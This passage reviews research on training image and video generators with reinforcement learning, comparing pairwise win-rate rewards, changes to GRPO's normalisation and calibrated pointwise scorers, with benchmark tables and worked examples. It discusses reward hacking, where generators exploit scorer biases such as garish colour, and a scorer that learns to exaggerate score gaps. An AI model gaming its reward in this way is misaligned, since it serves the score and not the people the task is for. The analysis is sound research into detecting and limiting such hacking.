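The judge is UnifiedReward-Think, a vision-language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict.

Suppose the pictures in the narrow group are A, B, C and D, in order of rising score, and the prompt asked for two cats on a red sofa, but only A shows two cats. A pointwise scorer that missed this would give A an advantage of −1.342 and make pictures like it less likely. A pairwise judge that detected the second cat would prefer A to each of the others. If its other preferences were inconsistent, with B preferred to C, C to D, and D to B, those three pictures would win one comparison each and get equal rewards. The win rates would be 1 for A and 1/3 for each of the others, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289, so A would have an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each.

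If the judge mistakenly prefers D to A, then A and D each have two wins and an advantage of +1, while B and C each have one win and an advantage of −1. The error helps D, but A still has a positive advantage.

Wang and colleagues give three reasons to expect better training from pairwise rewards. The first is that win rates are widely spread, near 1 for good pictures and near 0 for poor ones, so their standard deviation does not become tiny. In a group of eight that the judge can rank from best to worst, it is always about 0.33. But dividing by the standard deviation removes the spread again, which weakens this reason. The win rates of four fully ranked pictures produce the same advantages as the scores in both of Sun and colleagues' groups. If the judge ranks four nearly identical pictures by a trivial feature, training rewards that feature as strongly as it would with pointwise scores.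 Pairwise rewards can therefore protect the generator only if the judge ranks similar pictures more accurately than the scorer does.

The second reason to use pairwise rewards is that they are less sensitive to noise. A small fluctuation in a score affects win rates only if it reverses a comparison, and one wrong verdict in a group of eight shifts a picture's win rate by only a seventh, whereas an error in a pointwise score affects the picture's standing against all the others at once. An extreme picture also gets no higher reward than one that wins every comparison narrowly. This limits the incentive to produce extreme pictures within a group, but not over a whole run. If a judge always preferred the more colourful of two pictures, each round would produce more colourful pictures, and the most colourful of those would win the next round.

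The third reason is that people also judge similar pictures by comparing them. It is easier to say which of two portraits has the better hands than to rate each portrait out of five. A judge that sees both pictures can compare them directly, while a pointwise scorer has to express the difference through two separate ratings. UnifiedReward often fails to do this; it gave tied scores to many of Hong and colleagues' image pairs.

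### Results on FLUX.1-dev

To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on the same 5,000 prompts as in their pointwise runs, but used win rates from UnifiedReward-Think as the reward. They generated the training prompts with the same automated pipeline as the UniGenBench prompts. UniGenBench therefore resembles the training material, and GenEval and T2I-CompBench are more independent tests.

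| Measure | Untrained | Pointwise UnifiedReward | Pref-GRPO | Gain over pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniGenBench, overall | 61.30 | 63.62 | 69.46 | 5.84 |
| – rendering text | 32.18 | 34.44 | 47.13 | 12.69 |
| – logical reasoning | 30.91 | 32.05 | 44.09 | 12.04 |
| – compound descriptions | 47.04 | 52.32 | 62.43 | 10.11 |
| – relationships | 67.26 | 70.42 | 76.52 | 6.10 |
| – grammar | 60.96 | 62.43 | 63.27 | 0.84 |
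| – world knowledge | 88.92 | 89.72 | 90.35 | 0.63 |
| GenEval, overall | 62.92 | 67.28 | 70.53 | 3.25 |
| GenEval, binding attributes to objects | 42.25 | 49.50 | 57.25 | 7.75 |
| T2I-CompBench | 48.17 | 50.20 | 51.85 | 1.65 |

The largest gains came in rendering text and in logical reasoning, which covers prompts with causal or contrasting descriptions. Training on pointwise scores had barely improved either. In both areas a picture can look good and still be wrong, and a judge has to read the prompt closely to notice the error. The gains on the two outside benchmarks were smaller.

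Gemini-2.5-Pro evaluated the UniGenBench images, and Wang and colleagues compared 400 of its judgments with those of five human annotators. Its judgments matched the human majority 83% of the time overall, 84% for text and 79% for logical reasoning. Errors that affect all generators equally would shrink the measured differences between them, so such errors are unlikely to explain gains of twelve points.

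Pref-GRPO also scored higher on the automatic measures of image quality, even on UnifiedReward, where it scored 3.26 against 3.14 for the generator trained to maximise that score. Such measures had also risen for the oversaturated HPSv2 pictures, so they are weak evidence about hacking. The sample pictures are better evidence, because they keep the look of the original FLUX.1-dev late into training, without the garish colour or the darkening of the pointwise runs. However, the selection is too small to establish how often faults occur.

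The comparison changes both the reward model and the form of the reward. UnifiedReward-Think reasons before it answers and evaluates two images at a time, and either feature could improve how well the generator follows prompts. When Wang and colleagues converted UnifiedReward's pointwise scores into win rates, the darkening decreased considerably, but the benchmark results improved only a little.

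### Wrong verdicts and an added score

In one run reported in the revised version of *Pref-GRPO*, Wang and colleagues deliberately reversed each training comparison with a probability of 10%, roughly the rate at which people disagree about such pictures. The result on UniGenBench fell from 69.46 to 67.92 and on GenEval from 70.53 to 70.12, still well above the results of pointwise training with uncorrupted reward scores.

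This kind of noise is the easiest for win rates to absorb. A picture with a true win rate of $w$ has an expected win rate of

$$0.9\,w + 0.1\,(1-w) = 0.1 + 0.8\,w$$

after the reversals. The pictures keep their order on average, and dividing by the standard deviation undoes most of the compression. A judge with a consistent liking for dark or glossy pictures would err in the same direction in every group, and repeated comparisons would not average that out. The test therefore shows that Pref-GRPO tolerates careless labels, but reward hacking feeds on consistent biases, which the test did not include.

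In another run, Wang and colleagues added a CLIP score to the win rates. The match between picture and prompt improved slightly, from 69.46 to 70.02 on UniGenBench and from 70.53 to 71.26 on GenEval. Image quality slipped on all four automatic measures, including from 3.26 to 3.18 on UnifiedReward. The pictures showed no obvious reward hacking, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the win rates stabilised training enough to make an ordinary score safe to add. Adding HPSv2, which had ruined the pictures when used alone, would have tested that conclusion more severely than adding CLIP did.

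### Better judges

If Pref-GRPO depends on accurate comparisons, training with a better judge should produce a better generator. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from partly the same group, tested this with a new judge called UnifiedReward-Flex. The judge compares every pair on three fixed dimensions (agreement with the prompt, visual quality and aesthetics) and adds others that suit the prompt. For a picture of a child healing a wounded mythical beast, it added a dimension for narrative and interaction. It picks a winner on each dimension and then an overall winner.

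Training computes one advantage from a picture's average win rate over the three fixed dimensions and another from its overall win rate, then adds them with weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

Training FLUX.1-dev with the new judge and groups of nine images raised its UniGenBench score from 59.39 to 73.95. Training with UnifiedReward-Think gave 68.89, and training with pointwise UnifiedReward gave 60.87. With only the overall win rate as the reward, the new judge gave 71.13, so replacing the judge accounted for a little over two of the five points gained over UnifiedReward-Think, and adding the separate dimensions accounted for the rest.

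The advantage was smaller outside UniGenBench. On GenEval, UnifiedReward-Flex led UnifiedReward-Think by only 69.62 to 68.20. The judge and the model that scored UniGenBench in this study were both built on Qwen3-VL, so they may miss the same flaws, which would inflate the UniGenBench result. FLUX.2-klein, a stronger generator, also gained less, rising from 78.93 to 81.54 on UniGenBench. Its text rendering score rose from 55.75 to 69.54, but its scores for relationships and layout did not change.

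The same paper also reports results for the video generator Wan2.1. Training it on VideoReward, a pairwise-trained scorer that rates one clip at a time, reduced a standard measure of motion from 58.6 to 41.6. Visible errors are easier to avoid in a still scene. When the reward was instead a win rate from UnifiedReward-Think, the measure was almost unchanged at 58.3, and with UnifiedReward-Flex it rose to 70.8.

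### The order of the pictures

A pairwise judge can favour a picture because of its position in the pair. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, report that Pref-GRPO's released code compares each pair only once, always with the lower-numbered picture first. A judge that favours the first picture therefore gives higher win rates to pictures that happen to have low numbers. When Chang and colleagues used this procedure with Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model, shuffling the pictures changed the winner in 48.4% of groups of eight.

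Asking the judge about each pair in both orders reduces position bias. Lim and Gandelsman do this with a judge such as Gemini 3 Flash when training a language model to choose sampling settings. The judge may declare a tie, and they also count a comparison as a tie if the judge's two answers disagree. Win rates within the group then serve as rewards.

Ties discard some information, which Swap-Pair, the method of Chang and colleagues, recovers by adding the judge's log-odds from the two orders instead of counting votes. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Suppose the judge favours picture A over picture B by 0.3 on merit and gives the first-shown picture a bonus of 0.8. The log-odds for A are 1.1 when A is shown first and −0.5 when B is. The two votes disagree, but the bonus cancels when the values are added, leaving 0.6, so A wins. Each picture's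 reward is one point per win and half a point per tie.

Chang and colleagues held the judge fixed and changed only how they questioned it, which separates the value of comparing from the value of a better model. They first had Qwen3-VL-8B pick the best picture from a set and expressed the result as a share of the improvement that a perfect choice would bring:

| Way of asking the same judge | Gain by HPSv2.1 (8 pictures) | Gain by human ratings (9 pictures) |
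|---|---|---|
| Rate each picture alone | 43.1% | 31.0% |
| Show all pictures together | 47.5% | 27.6% |
| Compare each pair in one order | 47.7% | 30.7% |
| Compare each pair in both orders (Swap-Pair) | 64.2% | 38.0% |

By human ratings, comparing pairs of pictures in a single order was no better than rating each picture on its own, but comparing them in both orders was clearly better. This suggests that Pref-GRPO's own verdicts could be improved. It does not mean they were worthless, because Pref-GRPO's judge, UnifiedReward-Think, is trained for comparisons and may be less sensitive to order than Qwen3-VL-8B.

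The benefit carried over to training. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as the generator, Chang and colleagues measured how often HPSv2.1 scored the trained model's picture higher than the original model's. That share was 10.2 percentage points higher after training with Swap-Pair than after training with pointwise ratings from the same judge, and Swap-Pair also did better than one-order comparisons. HPSv2.1 scores are weak evidence on their own because they are associated with oversaturation, but people also preferred the Swap-Pair pictures. Swap-Pair also did better than Pref-GRPO's released reward when both used Pref-GRPO's judge.

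Chang and colleagues found that when the judge sees the whole group at once instead of in pairs, its verdict depends heavily on the presentation. Shuffling the eight pictures changed the top choice in 62.5% of groups and changed the sign of at least one picture's advantage in 89%. Replacing a picture that lost every pairwise comparison with another that also lost all of its comparisons could also change which of the remaining pictures won. Pairs avoid this because no third picture is present to influence the verdict.

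### Fewer comparisons

Comparing every pair takes many more calls to the judge as groups grow, and some later methods use fewer comparisons. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which trains language models to write long answers, runs small contests in rounds and needs 21 calls to the judge per question instead of 28. Its results were also 6.03 points better than with all 28 comparisons. This benefit may not extend to images, since Chang and colleagues found a tournament reward weaker than Swap-Pair for training an image generator.

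DiffusionART-Pairwise, from *DiffusionART* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), goes much further. It splits a group of $K$ pictures into $K/2$ separate pairs and compares each picture only once, so eight pictures need four comparisons. The winner of each pair receives 1 and the loser 0, or both receive ½ if they tie.

A reward based on a single comparison is crude, because a good picture may lose to an excellent one while a poor picture beats a worse one. Wan and colleagues compensate by pooling the pairs. Instead of using GRPO's step probabilities, their algorithm computes one direction of improvement for each prompt, from the covariance between the rewards and the images. With labels from pairs, this covariance reduces to

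$$C = \frac{1}{2K}\sum_{\text{pairs without a tie}}\left(x_0^{\text{win}} - x_0^{\text{lose}}\right),$$

which is proportional to the summed differences between winners and losers. The algorithm rescales $C$ to a fixed size and trains the generator to shift its denoising steps in that direction. Pooling matters. In a test on GenEval with 24 images per prompt, one shared direction from all twelve pairs reached a score of 0.91 after 400 steps, compared with 0.78 when each pair supplied its own.

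Wan and colleagues compared pairwise labels with ordinary scores only on video. After 400 steps, a generator trained on scores reached 13.64 on a measure of visual quality. Generators trained on pairwise labels reached 12.09 with eight videos per prompt and 12.24 with two, so a single comparison per prompt retained most of the gain with far less computation. Because the measure was also the training reward, the experiment shows how fast each version raises the score, but not whether pairwise labels prevent hacking.

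Pairwise rewards may not prevent the illusory advantage when there are only two pictures per prompt. Each update moves the model away from the loser and toward the winner, and rescaling gives the update full strength however slight the judge's preference was. Only a declared tie stops the update, so a judge that must pick a winner between two nearly identical pictures would recreate the illusory advantage.

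## The case that normalisation is at fault

Pref-GRPO replaces scores with win rates but still divides by each group's standard deviation. Sun and colleagues argued in May 2026 that this division is the mistake and that pointwise scores are usable without it. They agree with Wang and colleagues that GRPO turns tiny score differences into large advantages, but they blame the formula, because the scores correctly show that the differences are tiny. An algorithm that kept this information could give a group with a narrow spread of scores less influence on training than a group with a wide one.

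### How the division biases the advantage

Sun and colleagues support their view with a proposition about what GRPO computes on average. They treat the reward as uncertain and sort its possible values into $n$ bins. In bin $j$, which has probability $p_j$, a picture earns $r_j$, the generator's pictures earn $\bar r_j$ on average, and the rewards in a group have an expected standard deviation of $\sigma_j$. The picture's true advantage is the average of its lead over the bins:

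$$A = \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j\,(r_j - \bar r_j).$$

For large groups, the average advantage under GRPO is instead

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A] = \frac{G-1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\sigma_j+\epsilon}\;p_j\,(r_j-\bar r_j),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The factor $(G-1)/G$ is harmless, because it is the same for every picture. The factor $1/(\sigma_j+\epsilon)$ gives the most weight to the cases where the rewards differ least.

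Dividing by the standard deviation can even reverse the sign of an advantage. Suppose there are two equally likely bins. In one, the picture's reward is 0.001 above the average and the standard deviation is 0.001. In the other, its reward is 0.004 below the average and the standard deviation is 0.01. The picture's true advantage is the mean of the two differences, −0.0015. After the division, the differences become +1 and −0.4, which average +0.3, so training makes the picture more likely.

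The proposition is an approximation because it replaces each group's measured standard deviation with an expected value. Sun and colleagues justify this by showing that, for normally distributed rewards, the measured value is on average only 3.5% too low in groups of eight and 1.7% in groups of 16. But in a single group of eight, the measured value typically differs from the true one by about a quarter.

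The division changes how much a group counts compared with other groups, but not the order of the pictures within the group or the ratios between their advantages. The proposition therefore explains how noisy groups gain too much influence, but not why a scorer gives higher scores to pictures with garish colour.

### Removing the division and adding a power

Without the division, the advantage is just the centred reward, $\Delta_i = R_i - \operatorname{mean}\{R_j\}$. Its average equals the true advantage apart from the factor $(G-1)/G$, so the bias disappears. Sun and colleagues nevertheless think this change is too weak. They consider a small change $\delta\pi$ to the probabilities $\pi_0$ that the generator gives to its pictures, and weigh the gain in reward against the cost of moving. For a finite set of pictures $y$, the problem is

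$$\max_{\delta\pi}\;\sum_y r(y)\,\delta\pi(y) - \frac{1}{2\eta}\sum_y\frac{\delta\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\eta$ sets how cheap it is to move and the changes must sum to zero. The best change is proportional to $\pi_0(y)A(y)$. A picture with a tenth of the advantage gets a tenth of the push, and in their view this still lets too much noise through.

Their replacement, super-linear advantage shaping (SLAS), makes it cheaper to change the probability of pictures with large advantages. They divide the cost of each change by $|A(y)|^\gamma$, with $\gamma > 0$, and the best change becomes proportional to $\pi_0(y)\operatorname{sign}(A)\,|A|^{1+\gamma}$. In training, this gives

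$$\tilde A_i = \operatorname{sign}(\Delta_i)\,|\Delta_i|^{1+\gamma}.$$

SLAS also divides by a standard deviation taken over the whole batch, meaning all the groups generated for one round of training. Without any division, a scorer with a range of 0 to 100 would produce far larger updates than one with a range of 0 to 1. Dividing by a batch-wide value removes this dependence on scale but keeps the differences between groups.

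The earlier example of a wide group, with scores 0.01 apart, and a narrow group, with scores 0.001 apart, shows the effect. Suppose these two groups make up the whole batch and $\gamma = 1$, so that SLAS squares each centred reward and keeps its sign. The table gives the advantages of the best and second-best pictures in each group. The other two pictures have the same advantages with a minus sign.

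| Calculation | Wide, best | Wide, second | Narrow, best | Narrow, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by each group's deviation | 1.342 | 0.447 | 1.342 | 0.447 |
| Centre only | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Centre, divide by batch-wide deviation | 1.89 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Centre, square, divide by batch-wide deviation | 1.99 | 0.22 | 0.020 | 0.002 |

With a batch-wide deviation, the best picture in the wide group counts ten times as much as the best one in the narrow group. Squaring raises this to a hundred times. It also makes the best picture in each group count nine times as much as the second-best, instead of three times.

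SLAS assumes that large score differences are trustworthy. This is reasonable if the scorer's errors are small and random, but a biased scorer can also produce large differences. In the group that scored 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 4.4, squaring raises the top picture's advantage from 2.25 to about 5.1 times the size of the bottom picture's. If the 4.4 came from garish colour, SLAS would reinforce it more strongly relative to the rest of the group.

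This is one reason $\gamma$ cannot be arbitrarily large. Sun and colleagues derive an upper limit by requiring that no update move the generator too far. Their version for bounded rewards works only if centred rewards can exceed 1, since raising a number below 1 to a higher power makes it smaller. CLIP and HPSv2.1 scores are typically around 0.3, so their raw differences are well below 1, and the limit does not restrict $\gamma$ until the batch-wide division has rescaled them.

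Changing the division also leaves another weakness of GRPO in place. *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment* (2025) criticises division by near-zero standard deviations, but also points out that a group of poor pictures and a group of excellent ones can produce identical advantages. This happens because GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which SLAS still does.

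### Results with SLAS

Sun and colleagues compared SLAS with DanceGRPO on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older model with 0.9 billion parameters, and on FLUX.1-dev, which has 12 billion. Both methods used the same public prompts and the same reward, a weighted sum of HPSv2.1 and a CLIP score.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, both methods helped. DanceGRPO raised the GenEval score from 0.42 to 0.51 and SLAS raised it to 0.53. On FLUX.1-dev, the results diverged:

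| Measure | Untrained | DanceGRPO | SLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| – two objects | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| – counting | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| – attributing colours to objects | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| UniGenBench++, short prompts | 61.08 | 60.64 | 62.60 |
| – requested style | 86.20 | 76.30 | 82.30 |
| – rendering text | 37.64 | 28.16 | 28.16 |
| – logical reasoning | 27.52 | 37.61 | 41.06 |
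| UniGenBench++, long prompts | 69.22 | 65.72 | 68.32 |
| – requested style | 90.37 | 79.24 | 83.55 |
| – rendering text | 35.60 | 23.91 | 30.43 |

DanceGRPO's drop from 0.66 to 0.54 on GenEval is more than three times the drop Wang and colleagues measured after training the same generator on HPSv2 alone. GenEval fell even though the reward included a CLIP score, which DanceGRPO's developers had added to prevent oversaturation. The prompts may have contributed, because the original DanceGRPO work used a carefully selected private set. Sample pictures from the DanceGRPO run show exaggerated contrast and pixelated texture, both much weaker in the SLAS pictures.

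SLAS raised both its HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores higher than DanceGRPO did, so it did not avoid this damage simply by training more slowly. Earning more reward while also doing better on outside benchmarks is good evidence for the method. However, DanceGRPO did not improve the CLIP score at all, and that score is the part of the reward that measures agreement with the prompt. Some of the gap on GenEval may therefore come from how each method balanced the two scores, rather than from how it treated narrow groups.

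On long prompts, both methods left FLUX.1-dev worse than before training. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the training prompts, most of which are short. That cannot be the full explanation, because SLAS also lowered the scores for style and text rendering on short prompts, where its text score was the same as DanceGRPO's. HPSv2.1 and CLIP probably reward these skills too weakly to preserve them, and changing the normalisation cannot add information that the reward models' scores lack.

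The experiment also does not test SLAS's changes separately. SLAS removes the per-group division, adds a power and introduces a batch-wide division, so the gains could come entirely from the batch-wide division, which is simpler and which some training code already uses. The paper also gives no value for $\gamma$.

### Which division the code uses

According to *CANDOR*, Flow-GRPO's code already divides by the batch-wide standard deviation. DanceGRPO's code appears to follow the published per-group formula. A FLUX training script from FastVideo (2025), apparently a port of that code, computes both the mean and the standard deviation within each group when its grouping option is on. SLAS therefore improved on a baseline that divides by the per-group standard deviation, and might have improved less on Flow-GRPO.

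The aesthetic collapse of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium under PickScore occurred in a Flow-GRPO run. If that run used the batch-wide division in the published code, aesthetic collapse can occur without per-group division.

The same question applies to the runs in which Wang and colleagues observed oversaturation and darkening, since they also trained with Flow-GRPO. Their paper gives the per-group formula, but so does the Flow-GRPO paper, so the formula alone does not establish what the code did. If the code divided by the batch-wide standard deviation, a group with similar rewards would have received small advantages, and the illusory advantage would be a weaker explanation for the damage.

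A "batch-wide" standard deviation can be calculated in two ways. The *REINFORCE++* documentation for Swift, a library that trains language models, offers a choice between using the original rewards and using the rewards after subtracting each group's mean. The original rewards also vary because some prompts are harder than others, so their standard deviation stays large even if the spread within every group becomes small. With the centred rewards, if the spread in every group shrinks to a tenth of its former size, the batch-wide standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, and dividing by it returns all the advantages to full size. According to the formula in *CANDOR*, Flow-GRPO uses the original rewards. In one documented set-up for Flow-GRPO, the batch contains 32 prompts with 16 images each, so rewards could differ widely between prompts.

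### What the division is good for

Removing normalisation altogether can be worse than keeping it. In *GenRM-Flow*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) trained the video generator Wan2.1 with a reward computed from the errors two versions of the generator make when removing noise from a video. Training collapsed within about 250 steps on the raw reward, but was stable when they subtracted the group's mean and divided by its standard deviation.

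This result is weaker evidence for the division than it first appears, because the raw reward was apparently not centred either. The experiment removed two operations together, and the missing subtraction alone could have destabilised training. Moreover, the best results came from a third option, the softmax:

$$A_i = G\,\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{G}e^{r_j}} - 1.$$

When the rewards in a group are close together, this is approximately $r_i - \bar r$, the centred reward with no division. A narrow group therefore gets small advantages, as Sun and colleagues recommend. The exponential also favours the best videos in a group, much as the power used by Sun and colleagues does. Softmax scored 73.46 on a standard measure of motion, against 69.85 for division by the standard deviation, and also did better on the three other measures that Fu and colleagues report.

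Experiments on language models test more clearly what happens when only the division is removed. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the correct format. Without the division, the model learned to make correct calls about as well as with it, but its format reward failed to converge. Their method normalises each reward within the group, then the combined advantages over the batch. When they left out the batch-wide step, training sometimes failed.

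The division can also help a model learn from rare successes. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, analyse rewards that are either right (1) or wrong (0). If $k$ of $G$ answers are right, the group's standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

They prove that the update for a group points from the wrong answers toward the right ones, with a strength proportional to $\sigma$ with the division and to $\sigma^2$ without it. In a group of eight, $\sigma$ is 0.33 when one answer is right and 0.5 when half are. A hard prompt with one right answer therefore gets an update 66% as strong as an evenly split prompt does with the division, but only 44% as strong without it. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts, while the version without the division stalled on them.

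The same situation arises in image generation when a checker decides whether a picture shows exactly five apples. If the checker is reliable, training should strongly reinforce the single correct picture in a group of eight. The argument against the division applies best to continuous scores whose errors are about as large as the real differences between pictures.

Developers who combine several scorers have another reason to keep dividing by the standard deviation. Xu and colleagues divide each reward by its own standard deviation within the group before adding the rewards together. They call this step "critical" because it prevents the scorer with the largest numerical range from dominating the total.

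### Why scores in a group are so close

The division does harm mainly when the scores in a group are close together, as they usually are with CLIP and HPSv2.1. Sun and colleagues show examples where both scorers give very similar scores to visibly different pictures for the same prompt. Both measure how closely a picture matches the text, and pictures of the same subject tend to match it about equally well.

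Some training code makes the images themselves more alike by starting every image in a group from the same noise. DanceGRPO does this, and Flow-GRPO (2025) added an option for it in July 2025, according to its change log. The noise the sampler adds at each training step still makes these images differ, but they tend to share their layout. Sun and colleagues kept DanceGRPO's other settings, so their groups were probably narrow partly for this reason.

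Sharing the starting noise has two opposing effects on the quality of the signal, and the net result depends on which is larger. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.001 for the scorer's random errors and 0.002 for the pictures' true quality. Errors then account for 20% of the variance in the scores. If sharing the noise halves the standard deviation of true quality, their share rises to 50%. But the scorer may also make the same mistake about all the pictures when they have the same layout, and subtracting the group's mean removes a shared mistake.

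A developer can also leave out prompts that produce narrow groups, which is one of the remedies Sun and colleagues suggest. Xu and colleagues did this for Qwen-Image-2.0-RL while keeping the per-group division. Before training, they used the original generator to make a group of pictures for each candidate prompt, and the scorers rated them. They kept a prompt only if the difference between its highest and lowest reward exceeded a threshold. They describe this as a way to save computation, since prompts with uniform rewards provide little signal. Under per-group division, it also prevents those prompts from producing full-sized updates from very small differences in reward.

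The threshold can also exclude useful prompts. If the generator almost never renders a difficult sentence correctly, all its attempts may get similarly low scores, and the filter removes the prompt even though the generator has much to learn from it. The filter also runs only once, before training, whereas the scores within each group get closer together as the generator's pictures grow more alike. A prompt that passed at the start may later produce mostly noise. verl-omni's *Training Metrics* (2026), the documentation of a training library, recommends watching the average standard deviation within groups and treats a decline as an early warning that the reward is saturating. Repeating the filter during training would catch prompts that have become noisy, but it would also mean generating and scoring pictures that the update then ignores.

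## The case for calibrated pointwise scores

Wang and colleagues replace scores with win rates, while Sun and colleagues keep the scores but change how GRPO normalises them. Other developers keep both pointwise scores and the usual normalisation, and try to calibrate the scorer so that a rating of 4 means the same quality for every picture and prompt. Several of them built or tested pairwise alternatives before settling on scores for single images.

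### Ratings against choices at Qwen

Xu and colleagues compared two ways of training a scorer for texture and aesthetic quality while developing Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, which they described in June 2026. They fine-tuned one vision-language model to predict human ratings from one to five, and another with the same architecture on human choices between two images, using the Bradley–Terry loss. They drew the images for both from the same pool of recent generators, then used each scorer as the reward for training an image generator. They judged that the scorer trained on ratings led to finer texture and fewer artifacts, so they adopted ratings for all their vision-language scorers.

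The published evidence is a figure with sample pictures for three prompts: an autumn hillside, a lighthouse at dawn and a doctor in a clinic. Xu and colleagues give no benchmark results or human votes for this comparison and do not report how many labels each scorer was trained on.

The labels also differed in content. Annotators who rated images marked each one for quality, such as clarity and lighting, and for fidelity, meaning correct structure and no artifacts. Annotators who chose between images followed a fixed order of priority: agreement with the prompt, structural distortion, texture, then general appeal. Xu and colleagues argue that images from strong generators usually pass the first two tests, so texture and appeal decide the choice. But whenever one image missed part of the prompt, the choice carried no information about texture. The prompts for the rated images also came from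 portrait photographs, which may have helped the scorer trained on those ratings judge images of people.

Both scorers rate one image at a time when in use, so the comparison covers pairwise training but not win rates from a pairwise judge.

Reinforcement learning raised the model's Elo rating from 1115 to 1193 in an online arena where users vote between anonymous images from two models. At those ratings, the trained model would be expected to win about 61% of direct comparisons with the earlier version. Pointwise rewards can evidently improve a strong generator, but they did not prevent reward hacking here. When Xu and colleagues trained on all 40 denoising steps, the images deteriorated within a few iterations, so they had to restrict training to some of the steps.

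### What a ranking leaves out

Xu and colleagues attribute their result to the extra information in ratings, which record how good each image is and not just which of two is better. Suppose annotators would rate two mediocre images for one prompt 2.0 and 2.4, and two excellent images for another prompt 4.4 and 4.8. If they chose between the images in each pair instead, both pairs would produce the same label, a win for the second image. A scorer trained on these choices cannot learn that the loser of the excellent pair is far better than the winner of the mediocre pair. More choices between images for the same prompt would not help, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves all the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged.

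However, GRPO discards the same information. In groups of two, it would give both pairs advantages of −1 and +1. Xu and colleagues also normalise within groups, so the generator is not trained on the absolute level of their ratings. The ratings could still help indirectly, if learning what a 2 and a 4 look like also makes the scorer better at comparing pictures within a group.

In larger groups, the relative spacing of the scores does survive. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, tested how much this spacing is worth. Their method, Diffusion LAIR, does not use GRPO and generates no new pictures during training. It learns from Pick-a-Pic, a fixed collection with many images for the same prompt, after PickScore has scored every image. If a prompt has $N$ images with scores $r_i$, each image gets the weight

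$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r_j/\tau}} - \frac{1}{N},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the top scores. Suppose $\tau = 1$ and three images score 1, 2 and 3. Their weights are −0.24, −0.09 and +0.33. If the middle image scored 2.9 instead, the weights would be −0.27, +0.11 and +0.16. The ranking is the same, but training now encourages the middle image instead of discouraging it.

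Let $s_i$ measure how much better the trained generator removes noise from image $i$ than the original generator does. Diffusion LAIR minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i s_i + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^2.$$

The first term favours improvement on images with positive weights, and the second penalises large changes in either direction. The minimum is at $s_i = N w_i/(2\lambda)$, so every image has a finite target proportional to its weight. Common losses for winner-and-loser pairs have no such target and keep falling as the gap between the two images grows.

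To see which part of the scores mattered, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with less and less information from PickScore:

| Information used in training | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 21.24 | 0.17 |
| Ranks only | 21.73 | 0.58 |
| Winner only | 21.94 | 0.78 |
| Full scores | 21.99 | 0.81 |

The ranks-only version replaced each score with $(N-\text{rank})/(N-1)$, which equals an image's win rate in a fully ranked group. This version lost about a third of the gain on both measures. A version that used only the winner kept more than 90% of the gain, so most of the benefit came from identifying the best image, and the exact distances between scores added little.

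Both measures are automatic scores, and PickScore also supplied the training signal. The result also differs from what Wang and colleagues found with GRPO, where converting UnifiedReward's scores into win rates slightly improved benchmark results. One possible reason is that Diffusion LAIR's scorer never rates the images the generator produces during training. The generator therefore has little opportunity to exploit large but mistaken scores, the danger win rates are meant to reduce.

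### Learning from choices without stretching the scores

Human choices between pictures also contain information that ratings miss. Two pictures may both deserve an 8 and still differ in ways that people notice side by side. Bai and colleagues therefore trained their scorer, the Thinking Reward Model (October 2026), on ratings first and then on choices. For each picture, the scorer writes a checklist for the prompt, typically of 8 to 14 points, marks each point as passed or failed, and then gives a score from 0 to 10. It learned this procedure from about 20,000 rated examples of image generation and 28,000 of image editing, and then trained on about 4,000 pairs.

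In their first version of the second stage, the scorer rated the two images of a pair separately and earned the reward

$$M = \sigma\!\left(\frac{s^+ - s^- - m}{\tau}\right),$$

where $s^+$ is the score of the preferred image, $s^-$ is the score of the other, $m$ is a margin and $\tau$ sets how sharply the reward responds to the gap. This is the Bradley–Terry probability with a margin, and it always increases with the gap. Take $m=0$ and $\tau=1$, and suppose the preferred image is only slightly better. Scores of 7.2 and 6.8 earn 0.60, scores of 9 and 5 earn 0.98, and scores of 10 and 0 earn almost 1. The order was right from the start, but the scorer gains by exaggerating the difference. Bai and colleagues observed this during training and call it score polarisation: the scores of preferred images kept rising and those of the others kept falling.

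Unlike this version, ordinary Bradley–Terry training discourages excessive score gaps because it minimises $-\log M$, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. If 60% of annotators prefer the first image, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.41, where the predicted probability is also 60%. When $M$ itself is the reward, the same votes give an average reward of $0.6M + 0.4(1-M) = 0.4 + 0.2M$, which rises with every increase in the gap. Polarisation is therefore less of a danger for scorers such as HPSv3, as long as their labels include some disagreement.

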